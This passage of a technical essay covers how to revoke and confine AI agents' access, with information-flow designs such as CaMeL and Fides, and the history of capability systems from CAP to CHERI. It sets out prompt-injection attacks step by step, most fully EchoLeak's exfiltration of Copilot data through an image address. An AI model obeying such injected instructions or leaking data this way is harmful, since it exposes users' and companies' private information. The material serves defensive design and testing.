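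Zhu and Wang's remedy is to stop issuing authority under the old grant and then have every service involved install a "fence", which rejects any later action that depends on the grant. Each service also has to account for what it accepted before the fence was in place. In their tests, a scheduled action still took effect in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in one run that also stopped issuing new authority. The fence rejected the action in all four runs that used one, even after a restart. The tests show why a fence is necessary, but they used simulated services, so they don't show how many real services could install one. If a service offers no way to block or check old work, the operator can't confirm that the agent has stopped.

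Helpers create a similar problem. If the contracts agent gave its helper a reference that goes through the agent's own forwarder, switching off the forwarder cuts off access for both. If the helper has a separate token, someone has to revoke that too or wait for it to expire. Stopping the helper's process might be excessive, because the helper may also be working for another user. Zhu and Wang would let the shared work continue only if the other user's grant is sufficient by itself and the system explicitly moves the work to that grant.

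Revocation also may not stop a call that has already begun. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports tests of six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, a tool's action could take effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled. In Python, this happened when the tool ran in a separate thread, which kept running after the framework stopped waiting for it. The gateway therefore has to check the grant immediately before the action takes effect, not just when the model proposes it.

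Once the gateway has submitted the message to Dana, only the mail service can cancel it. If the connection then times out, the gateway can't determine whether the message was sent. Revoking the grant prevents another attempt but doesn't resolve this uncertainty. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the use reserved until the service confirms what happened, and giving every attempt at the same action the same identifier so that the service can recognise duplicates. This is harder with an agent because the model may reword the message or switch tools after a timeout, which makes the new attempt look like a different action. Trusted software should therefore attach the identifier to the permission to send one message, whatever text the model writes.

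### What revocation can't undo

After the launcher revokes access to Acme's contract, the text the agent has read is still in the model's context. The agent may also have copied it into the summary, its notes or a message to the helper. Trusted software can end the session and delete the files it has tracked, but it can't take back a message Dana has received or delete a copy on someone else's server.

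Revocation therefore protects a document best if it happens before the agent reads it. If the agent works through the suppliers one at a time, the launcher can wait to grant access to each contract until the agent reaches it. Then, if the user stops the task during the first contract, the other two never enter the model's context.

### How to test revocation during a run

The tester should replace the model with a script and use a test mail service that can delay messages. The script opens Acme's contract through the folder, keeps the returned object, passes a reference to a helper, schedules one message and starts sending another. While the mail service delays the second message, the tester revokes the grant and has the script try to use everything it still holds.

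| Attempt after revocation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open another contract through the folder | Refusal |
| Read Acme's contract through the object obtained earlier | Refusal |
| Use the helper's reference | Refusal |
| Restart the gateway and use an old handle | Refusal |
| Let the scheduled time pass | No message, unless the grant explicitly allowed it |
| Let the delayed message continue | Cancellation, or a record that it went out or may have gone out |
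| Use an unrelated grant | Success |

The tester should check the services' own records, because a framework may report an action as cancelled even though it later takes effect. As a control, the tester should repeat the run without the revocation. Every attempt should then succeed if budgets and expiry times allow it.

If the grant includes a token that can't be revoked, the script should keep using it as fast as the service allows, and the tester should count the calls that succeed after the decision to revoke the grant. If the service allows two calls a second and the token has 30 seconds left at that point, at most 60 calls should succeed. A 61st success means that the service isn't enforcing the rate limit or the expiry time.

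## What an agent can still leak or damage within its grants

An agent can stay within a correct grant and still do harm. Suppose Birch's contract mentions a discount that the user may see but Dana may not, and Acme's contract contains a hostile instruction to make a table of every supplier's discount. The contracts agent reads three files and sends Dana one message, all within its grants, and Dana learns Birch's discount. The hostile instruction could also include a false price for Acme, which Dana would then read in a message from a colleague.

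The harms that remain fall into four groups, which can overlap:

| Harm | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Leak through a permitted channel | The message tells Dana about Birch's discount | Rules about who may receive each piece of data |
| Harmful combination of permitted actions | An agent that also has a web tool puts contract prices in the address of a page it fetches | Rules about combinations, or separate agents |
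| Wrong content | The summary repeats the false price | Comparison with the source |
| Mistaken but authorised choice | The agent sends an unfinished summary and uses up its only message | A better model, or a rule about the order of steps |

### How EchoLeak turned permitted accesses into a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, the security researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack worked:

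1. The email's instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier let them through. The email had sections on common topics such as staff leave, which made Copilot likely to retrieve it.
2. When the employee asked about one of these topics, Copilot put the email and internal documents into the same context.
3. The email told the model to put the most sensitive information it could find into the address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed this format.
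4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. It could load images only from certain sites, including Microsoft Teams, but a Teams service would fetch pages from other servers on request, so the data reached the attacker.

Microsoft had a fix by June 2025 and confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Copilot had permission to read both the email and the documents, and the browser had permission to contact Teams. Someone reviewing each permission separately might have approved them all. Okta, which sells access-management software, concludes that "Every action was authorized," but this is an overstatement because the filter should have removed the link. Willison (2025) blames a "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

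Narrower grants would have limited what Copilot could leak, but an assistant that answers questions about private documents has to read some of them. Stopping answers from loading images would have closed this channel.

### Following data after an agent has read it

Access control determines whether a program may read Birch's contract. Information-flow control also restricts where the contents may go afterwards. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes software that labels each piece of data, gives matching labels to anything derived from it, and checks the labels before each action.

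A confidentiality label can list the people who may read something. Text derived from several sources may go only to people who could read all of them:

```
Acme's contract:    {user, Dana}
Birch's contract:   {user}
Summary of both:    {user, Dana} ∩ {user} = {user}
```

Dana is not in the last set, so the software blocks the message or asks the user. The rule also catches leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, an agent answering a user's email has read confidential sales figures from one colleague and a question from another, who isn't yet supposed to know the figures.

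The software doesn't check what the summary says, so it would also block a harmless summary that leaves out the discount. To avoid this, someone would have to label the discount separately and keep it from the model that writes the summary.

An integrity label records whether data comes from a trusted source. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines integrity and confidentiality labels in two rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send data only to people who may read it. The second rule doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an injection can leak.

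Labels can track copied data more easily than information an observer infers from the agent's actions. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, notes that an agent can leak one bit by calling or not calling a tool. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so 20 visible yes-or-no choices could reveal it. Costa and colleagues don't try to stop such leaks, because that would rule out nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private.

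### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, uses two language models. The planner sees the user's request but none of the data. A quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how they work together. For the contracts task, the planner might write this program:

```
acme  = read(c1)
birch = read(c2)
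cole  = read(c3)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise", acme, birch, cole)
send_to_dana(summary)
```

1. An interpreter runs the program and labels each contract with its source and permitted readers.
2. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the interpreter gives it the combined labels of the three contracts.
3. Before sending the message, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the summary and its labels to a policy function, which allows or refuses the call.

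The hostile line in Acme's contract can change the summary but can't add a step to the program. If Dana isn't one of Birch's readers, the policy can block the message.

CaMeL uses the word "capabilities" for labels that record where a value came from and who may read it. An object capability, by contrast, lets its holder act on something. An agent gains authority when it receives another object capability, but combining data from another source usually reduces the number of places it may send the result. The contracts agent benefits from both mechanisms, because its mail capability fixes the recipient and the labels determine whether that recipient may have the contents.

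The labels matter more when the program has to find a recipient in untrusted text. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan extracts Bob's address from a chat channel and sends a message to it. An attacker who posts a false address can redirect the message without changing the plan. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients stops this attack, but it also blocks the message when the address is genuine.

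Dongol found the same trade-off in a machine-checked model. The two-model design leaked without labels. Adding labels made it secure unless the attacker could see refused requests, for example in a log. But the labels also blocked the honest reply.

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time. CaMeLoT adds rules about the whole plan and checks them before the agent calls any tool. A rule could require the agent to read all three contracts before it sends anything, which would prevent one kind of unfinished summary. Because the check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

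*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of restricted Python, whose dynamic types and error handling make it hard to give strong guarantees about data flow. It recommends putting labels into the language's types, as TACIT later did with classified text.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and similar designs reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% in 2025 results. Later results vary widely. In the comparison with TACIT, CaMeL completed most workspace cases with one model but almost no travel tasks with another.

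*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still choose which planned branch the agent took. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click it, because closing cookie notices was part of the plan. Labels help less here, since "click" could mean almost anything.

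### Fides and Context-to-Execution Integrity

Costa and colleagues' system, Fides, lets the model choose each step as it works. Fides puts untrusted tool results into variables, so the model sees a name such as "email 1" instead of the text. The model can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. If the model opens the variable, Fides treats the model's later decisions as untrusted.

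Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no to "Is there a meeting request?" A policy may allow the agent to act on that answer, since one bit can't contain an attacker's instructions. But an attacker could still cause the model to answer wrongly. Costa and colleagues note that an email could also instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary.

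With GPT-4o, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides without its policy checks, and none against Fides with them. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues reclassified some of the benchmark's successes by hand, including messages that the policy allowed and attacks that only changed text. Some harm that the policy permits may therefore have remained despite the count of zero.

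The checks also blocked legitimate work. These are the percentages of tasks completed without an attack:

| GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) lets the model read untrusted text and propose actions, then checks each proposed action just before it takes effect. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a log from a failed software build. The log may supply the path of the file to repair, once trusted code has validated the path, but it can't fill in the field that records approval of the change.

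CXI also checks the exact effect of a change and whether the action should happen. The last check uses up a one-time permission, so a retry prompted by hostile text can't send a second message. This permission is closer to an object capability than CaMeL's labels are, although CXI ties it to one fully specified action.

In 400 runs on software repositories, CXI let no unauthorised action take effect, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 of the other runs, the software couldn't parse the model's output, and in 61 the change never received authorisation. In the remaining 35, the agent made an authorised change that didn't complete the task, a kind of mistake CXI isn't designed to catch.

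### The cost of strict rules

Some users want outside text to determine what the agent does, such as when they ask it to pay the bill described in a file or complete the tasks listed in an email. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including nearly half of the banking tasks, as ones where the right steps depend on tool results. A rule that prevents untrusted text from influencing payments will block many of these tasks.

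Dongol analyses an even simpler rule, which withdraws the tools an attacker could misuse as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. This rule protects strongly against injected calls, but the contracts agent would lose its mail function when it opened the first contract, so Dana would never receive the summary.

**Policies take work to write, and people make mistakes in them.** Santos-Grueiro's policies for 24 kinds of action covered 149 fields. A first audit found 18 problems. Half were severe, such as accepting ordinary text as proof of approval. Someone may also forget to label a tool. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental version of Fides for developers, warns that Fides treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public.

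Checks on data flow can stop leaks only through the channels they cover. Costa and colleagues' design checks tool calls but by default treats answers to the user as harmless, and the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an answer. Developers can extend the checks to answers, but a policy that treated Microsoft Teams as a safe destination would still have missed the leak.

Approval prompts can return when a policy blocks an action. Microsoft's version can ask the user to approve the blocked action. Once the agent has read untrusted text directly, the rest of its run counts as untrusted, so the user may get many of these requests.

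Even so, strict rules may require far fewer approvals than current practice. Kolluri and colleagues compared Fides with an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, that agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals across its completed AgentDojo tasks, while Fides needed 18.8. Fides completed 50.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the other agent. Prudentia, an improved version of Fides that tells the model about the rules so that it can take them into account when planning, completed 59.1% without approval.

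Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But the user then vouches for everything in the email, including any instructions an attacker has hidden in white text. The experiments also assumed that people would approve or refuse correctly, but most of Anthropic's testers did not do so when they saw a dangerous command.

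### Whether better models make strict rules unnecessary

Current models resist most familiar attacks. In Trajectory Labs' test, attacks on Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, even without permission checks. A company might reasonably refuse to give up a large share of an agent's usefulness to remove such a small risk. Better models can also reduce harms that strict rules don't prevent, such as false prices and unfinished summaries. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks but not against a model's own mistakes.

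However, a low success rate is measured only on the attacks someone tried, and real attackers can keep adapting. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study whose attacks got past a combination of two training methods every time, and past twelve other defences about as easily. EchoLeak got past a classifier by using ordinary wording. Even if the rate stayed at 0.09%, 10,000 attacks would produce about nine successes, and a single one could expose a company's data.

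How well a defence works can also depend heavily on the model. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that a defence that halved attack success on Claude Haiku could provide no benefit on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Dongol makes a more basic objection to spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model won't follow instructions in it. The method is secure only if the model respects the marks, which the attacker is trying to prevent.

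Strict rules protect only the data and channels that somebody labelled correctly, so a supporter of better models could object that this protection is conditional too. But a developer can inspect the labels and add a missing one, while nobody can yet inspect a model and rule out every successful attack.

The evidence therefore favours strict rules when an agent combines private data, outside text and a way to send data out, especially if a leak would be serious. Strict rules are harder to justify for an agent that reads only public material and can't do lasting damage. Better models also let agents complete more tasks under strict rules. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. In the contracts task, labels can keep Birch's discount from Dana, but the accuracy of the summary still depends on the model.

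### How to test for harm within a grant

Dongol's way of proving a leak also works as a practical test. The tester runs the task twice with the same hostile text but a different secret, for example a Birch discount of 10% and then 15%. Nothing Dana or an outsider can see should depend on the discount, including the message, its timing, web requests and visible errors. As before, the tester needs several runs of each version or a script in place of the model. As a positive control, the tester should change a price that Dana is allowed to see and check that her summary changes too.

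The tester can check for wrong content by adding a false price to one contract and comparing the summary with a list of the correct prices. The tester needs to count these failures separately because they don't mean that the grant was too broad.

The tester should also add a tool without labels and check whether the software treats the tool's results as untrusted and private. Finally, running ordinary tasks without an attack will show how many the agent completes without approval and how many approvals the others need.

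## Why capability systems saw limited adoption, from KeyKOS to CHERI

Researchers have built working capability systems since the 1970s, yet most programs still run with their users' full authority. Anyone who proposes capabilities for agents has to explain why earlier systems spread so little and whether the same obstacles still apply.

### Capability computers of the 1970s and 1980s

The Cambridge CAP computer, a university project that ran from 1970 to 1977, checked a capability on every access to memory. *The Cambridge CAP Computer and its protection system* (Needham and Walker, 1977) describes its aim as giving each module of a program access to exactly the data it needed. CAP had its own operating system, and people at Cambridge used it for ordinary computing, but it remained a research machine.

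CAP's protection had high overhead. Levy (1984), in *The Cambridge CAP Computer*, explains that a user's program needed four extra memory accesses to read one word, because the machine had to look up two capabilities and two table entries. A unit with 64 registers stored recent lookups to avoid most of this work. CAP could also protect each object with its own set of procedures, but this took so much time and space that the operating system's designers rarely used it. Programs also couldn't easily pass capabilities to each other, because each capability was a position in one process's table. An agent's handle c2 has the same limitation, so a gateway has to translate it before a helper can use it.

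Intel's iAPX 432, released in 1981, brought similar ideas to a commercial processor. It checked that every memory access stayed inside the object the program was using. Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues (1985), in *Instruction Sets and Beyond*, cite tests in which it took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX 11/780, a popular computer of the time. They used Intel's simulator to find out why:

- The compiler did almost no optimisation, so programs often repeated expensive calculations.
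- The processor had no data cache and no local data registers, and it sent both data and addresses over the same 16 pins. It spent 25–40% of its time waiting for memory.
- Every procedure call set up a new protected context, even when the program didn't need one. Allowing unprotected calls would have made one benchmark run 20% faster.

Only the third problem came from protection, and Intel could have avoided much of it by letting programmers choose. But protection would still have slowed the 432. Smotherman's *Intel 432 (1975-1985)* summarises an estimate by Colwell's group that even a much improved version would have been two to three times slower because of its style of object orientation. The Chip Letter's *iAPX432* reports that Intel admitted to spending about $25 million on the project; other estimates go up to $100 million.

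IBM had more commercial success with the System/38 of 1978 and its successor, the AS/400. Some pointers on these machines contained access rights to an object, so a program that held one needed no further permission to use it. But if an administrator later restricted access to the object, existing pointers kept working. IBM removed these pointers in an early release of the AS/400's operating system because people had come to see them as a security risk, and the product line continues today without them.

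### KeyKOS, EROS and later software

KeyKOS, an operating system for IBM mainframes, used capabilities for every resource. It began at Tymshare, a time-sharing company, and Key Logic later sold it. Key Logic failed in 1991, which made KeyKOS hard to license, and the system didn't run on the cheap processors that were becoming standard.

Jonathan Shapiro and others therefore rebuilt the design for ordinary PCs from public documents, calling it EROS. By 1999 it was competitive in speed with L4, a family of operating-system kernels known for fast communication between programs. Researchers had also proved that its confinement mechanism worked. But nobody deployed EROS outside research. In 2003 Shapiro described security problems in how EROS, L4 and similar systems made programs wait for each other's replies. Work moved to a successor, Coyotos, but had stopped by 2009.

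Google's Caja let a website include other people's JavaScript without giving it control of the page. Caja rewrote the code so that the code could use only the objects the page passed to it. Google used Caja in products such as Google Sites, but shut it down in January 2021. By then Google was no longer actively developing it, and researchers had reported several security flaws. Some of Caja's ideas are still used in Hardened JavaScript.

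Capsicum has been part of FreeBSD since version 9.0. Google engineers wrote a version for Linux, but Linux's developers never adopted the whole system. They later added a way to enforce one of Capsicum's main rules, that a file lookup must stay inside a given folder.

CloudABI extended Capsicum's model into a complete environment for running programs. It left out the standard Unix functions that depend on ambient authority, so developers had to adapt and recompile their programs. Its creators abandoned it in 2020 for lack of interest and recommended WASI instead.

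Fuchsia, Google's newer operating system, gives programs access to resources through handles that its kernel controls. In 2021 Google began installing it on Nest Hub smart displays, whose owners saw almost no difference. Google wrote nearly all the software on those displays. Fuchsia didn't replace Android on phones, which have to run apps from thousands of companies. Fuchsia's developers have since built Starnix, a layer that runs unmodified Linux programs.

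### CHERI

An ordinary pointer is a number that gives a location in memory, so a faulty C program can use it to read or overwrite the wrong data. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI designed, turns pointers into capabilities. Each one also records which range of memory it covers and what a program may do there. A hidden tag bit marks it as genuine, and the processor clears the tag if a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data. A program can narrow a pointer's range but can't widen it.

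Suppose a malformed contract makes a PDF reader write 120 bytes into a space meant for 100. On an ordinary processor, the last 20 bytes may overwrite important data, which attackers can exploit to take over the program. CHERI stops the write at the boundary. CHERI would not limit who the contracts agent can email, because that depends on the mail service and the gateway.

*CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says CHERI addresses up to 70% of common known vulnerabilities. CHERI can also divide one process into separate compartments, but that use was less mature. In a February 2026 talk, Malenko put total investment by governments and industry at about $300 million over 15 years of development. The largest demonstration was Morello, a high-performance experimental processor that Arm built under a £187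 million UK programme (Watson, Moore and colleagues, *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board*). Companies and universities received Morello machines for evaluation.

CHERI products are only beginning to appear. Codasip, a processor designer, announced the first commercial version of CHERI for RISC-V processors in October 2023, according to RISC-V International's *Codasip Announces First Commercial Implementation of CHERI Memory Protection* (2023). CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most adopters were still evaluating the technology, building prototypes or running early pilots. Finney's *CHERI Adoption Programme* (2026) listed processors that can run Linux among the main things still missing. Most agents on servers run on Linux, so their operators can't yet buy CHERI protection for them.

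SCI Semiconductor, a British company, has made its first CHERI chips and describes demand as overwhelming, but *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026) reports just over £2 million in orders and £7.7 million in government contracts. These figures suggest that there is real interest but that the market still depends heavily on public money.

### Capabilities that did spread

Almost every programmer uses something close to a capability. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), a defense of capabilities against common criticisms, calls Unix file descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. One difference is that programs send descriptors to each other through sockets, and access control lists determine who can connect to a socket, so confining descriptors depends partly on those lists. Unix programmers adopted descriptors as a convenient way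 to read and write files, not because they wanted a capability system.

The seL4 kernel found users among manufacturers that build whole devices. It ran on an autonomous helicopter in a US military research programme, and the carmaker NIO has used it in its vehicles' software. These manufacturers can design their software around seL4's strict separation, and an attack on a helicopter or car is dangerous enough to justify the work.

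WebAssembly has spread furthest of the recent systems and now runs in browsers, servers and plug-in systems. Developers adopted it mainly to run fast code from many languages in a browser or on different machines. A WebAssembly module also starts without access to anything outside itself, which made it a good base for WASI. But many deployments give modules broad access through their imports, so narrow grants of access are less common than WebAssembly itself.

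### Five explanations for the limited adoption

**Slow hardware** explains much of the 432's failure and some of CAP's limits. It doesn't explain the later failures, since EROS was fast and Capsicum needs no special processor. In *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* (1984), Levy concluded that capability addressing was probably not inherently slower than ordinary virtual memory if the processor stored recent lookups. Levy was more worried about complexity, because the 432 and System/38 were among the most complex computers then in existence and hardware mistakes are hard to correct.

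**Incompatibility with existing programs** fits more of the cases. CloudABI and WebAssembly both start programs without ambient authority, but CloudABI asked developers to give up familiar Unix functions in return for better security, while WebAssembly also gave them a new place to run their code. Fuchsia succeeded on a display that ran few outside programs, but not on phones. Capsicum survived inside FreeBSD, where old programs can ignore it. WebAssembly also had the support of every major browser company, so compatibility isn't the only difference between it and CloudABI.

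Even CHERI, whose designers tried hard to keep old programs working, requires some changes to existing code. DSIT says C and C++ programs need few changes, and that recompiling them for telecoms equipment would take less effort than rewriting them in Rust, a memory-safe language. But it also says developers have to rewrite code to get CHERI's full benefits.

**The work required of programmers** is harder to separate from incompatibility. Capsicum required only small changes to some programs but much more work on others, such as gzip. The work also continues after the first version. Caja had to keep up with changing browsers, and its flaws became dangerous once Google stopped updating it. The CHERI Alliance reports skills shortages and incompatible sets of development tools. This work probably doesn't explain the limited adoption on its own, because programmers take on comparable work when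 customers demand it.

**The difficulty of seeing who holds what** is a plausible objection with less historical support. An administrator can see who can read the payroll file by checking its access control list, but in a capability system, references to the file may be spread across any number of programs. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that administrators like lists because they can grant access to people they know by name. They reply that a list of people can't be used to give different permissions to two programs run by the same person. The clearest commercial example of the problem is IBM's old pointers, which were unaffected by later changes to permissions. But this problem didn't cause CAP's difficulties or the 432's, and KeyKOS could check what a new program held before starting it.

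**Weak commercial incentives** are the explanation that fits CHERI best. DSIT describes a deadlock in which manufacturers won't build hardware without software for it, developers won't write software for hardware that doesn't exist, and customers don't ask for either because they are unaware of the risks. On phones, CHERI would also compete for chip space with features that customers notice. But some customers may know the risks and have judged that the protection wasn't worth its price, especially when they could patch flaws later or leave others to bear the damage.

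KeyKOS and Intel's 432 had commercial problems too, but weak incentives don't explain why Intel spent so much on a slow product. The cases suggest that security alone rarely persuaded people to replace software that worked. Capabilities spread when they came with something else people wanted, or when one organisation controlled the whole system.

### The three myths

Another possible explanation is that people rejected capabilities because they misunderstood them. Miller and colleagues identify three false beliefs:

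| Myth | What is true in it | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access control lists and capabilities are equivalent | Both can represent the same table of permissions at one moment | They differ in how programs name objects and how permissions change |
| Capabilities can't confine a program | If anyone can pass a capability to anyone, nobody can contain it | In an object-capability system, a program can pass one only to an object it can already reach |
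| Nobody can revoke a capability | Nobody can remove a reference from its holder | The grantor can hand out a forwarder and switch it off |

"Capability Myths Demolished" disputes the myth that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent. It argues that a list has to name the programs or people it covers. Programs start and stop too often to list individually, so real systems list user accounts, and all of one user's programs get the same access. A capability system can give each running program its own access. It also lets a program manage the capabilities it holds, whereas permission to edit an object's list usually lets someone change everyone's access to that object.

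Much of the second myth comes from an argument Earl Boebert made in 1984. He imagined a program with access to secrets (High) and one without (Low). High may read Low's files but must not write to them, because doing so could leak a secret.

1. Low holds a capability to write to its own file, and copies that capability into the file as data.
2. High reads the file and so obtains the capability.
3. High uses it to write a secret into Low's file, where Low can read it.

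Boebert's argument is correct if programs can store capabilities as ordinary data. But KeyKOS, EROS and most other capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a high-security program could read the data in a low-security program's file but not take a capability from it. Later authors still cited Boebert as proof that capabilities couldn't confine programs. In his 1988 thesis, Paul Karger called this a fundamental inability of capability systems, although he explained eight pages later how KeyKOS achieved confinement.

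Boebert's attack would work on many AI agents, because a random string that grants access is ordinary text that one agent can pass to another. Suppose a web research agent has a string that lets it write to a public page, and saves the string in a shared note. If the contracts agent reads the note, it can use the string to publish a supplier's prices. A handle that works only in one agent's capability table would prevent this.

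*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, gives another reason for the mistaken proofs. Earlier analyses considered only which programs held which references and ignored what the programs did with them. In such an analysis, a forwarder appears to give permanent access, because the holder keeps its reference to the forwarder even after someone switches the forwarder off.

The USENIX Security conference rejected *Capability Myths Demolished* in 2003, as Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread*. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, Jerry Leichter praised the paper but objected that it lets capability systems solve problems with clever constructions while comparing them only with basic access control lists. VMS, a 1970s operating system, combined several lists and could take account of which program was running. He also thought the paper used examples that suited capabilities and omitted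 harder ones, such as deciding who belongs to a changing group of workers.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, a reply in that discussion, Frantz (2015) wrote that the paper used no extensions. A forwarder is an ordinary object, and systems such as KeyKOS had followed the same rules for decades. This answers the charge that the paper added features to capabilities, but Frantz didn't explain why better lists couldn't do more. A company could, for example, give every agent its own account and write a list for each task. That would remove much of the excess authority, though the agent would still name files with strings that an attacker could influence.

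Misunderstanding of capabilities probably discouraged some researchers, and Miller and colleagues cite projects that added checks to solve nonexistent problems. But misunderstanding can't explain the most expensive failures. Intel, Google and Arm all understood capabilities well enough to build them, and Intel's 432 was on sale three years before Boebert's argument appeared. IBM's pointers couldn't be revoked, so its decision to remove them didn't rest on a misconception about capabilities in general.

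### Which obstacles apply to agents

| Obstacle | Historical evidence | Present force for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Slow hardware | The 432 was 10–20 times slower than a VAX, but EROS was fast | Weak |
| Incompatibility | CloudABI attracted little interest, while WebAssembly spread | Moderate: weak for new tools, strong for old services and shells |
| Work for programmers | gzip needed 16% more code for Capsicum, and Caja needed constant upkeep | Moderate, and falling as models write more of the code |
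| Seeing who holds what | IBM's pointers survived changes to permissions | Weak behind one gateway, stronger across companies |
| Weak incentives | CHERI has little commercial demand after about $300 million of investment | Strong |
| Misunderstanding | Researchers repeated Boebert's argument for years | Moderate, because "capability" still has several meanings |

Slow checks matter much less for agents than they did for the 432. CAP and the 432 had to check every memory access, while an agent's gateway checks each tool call. Even TACIT's compiler, one of the slower checks, usually finishes in under a second, and a language model often takes seconds to choose its next action.

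Compatibility is easier too, because developers are still writing the interfaces between agents and tools. MCP's July 2026 revision required many of them to change how their servers remember earlier calls. Developers who have to add a handle for this can make it a capability with little extra work. A gateway can also protect one tool at a time, as Capsicum does with programs, so nobody has to replace a whole operating system.

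The services behind those tools are older, and many accept only broad tokens, so someone still has to build and secure a gateway that adds limits such as "Dana only". This problem is hardest for coding agents because they run so many programs written for ambient authority.

Models can write many of the missing wrappers. TACIT's library has about 1,000 lines, and developers can reuse it for different tasks. A wrapper that sends one message to Dana might take 20 lines, which a person can review once instead of approving every message. But a careless wrapper may look safe while accepting any recipient, and even a security researcher's policies for Context-to-Execution Integrity contained severe mistakes at first. Developers also need to update the wrappers when a service changes, or the wrappers may fall out of use, as Caja did.

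A newer obstacle is that users want general-purpose agents. The manufacturer of a smart display knows what its programs will do, but someone who buys a personal assistant may ask it to book a flight and then sort old photographs. Each request needs a different grant, so capabilities are likely to spread first in repeated work that one template can cover.

The hardest obstacle may be commercial. Capabilities could offer users fewer interruptions, much as WebAssembly offered developers portability, but automatic approval can do the same without new tool interfaces or narrow grants. Anthropic could make auto mode the default in Claude Code without asking other companies to change their services, whereas Semgrep's proposal for task-specific capabilities in A2A needs cooperation from everyone who builds agents on the protocol.

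Large customers could change this. DSIT recommends that the UK government ask for memory safety when it buys technology, to give manufacturers a reason to offer it before ordinary customers demand it. Companies that buy agents could similarly require suppliers to show that an agent with access to three contracts can't open a fourth, even when a script replaces the model.
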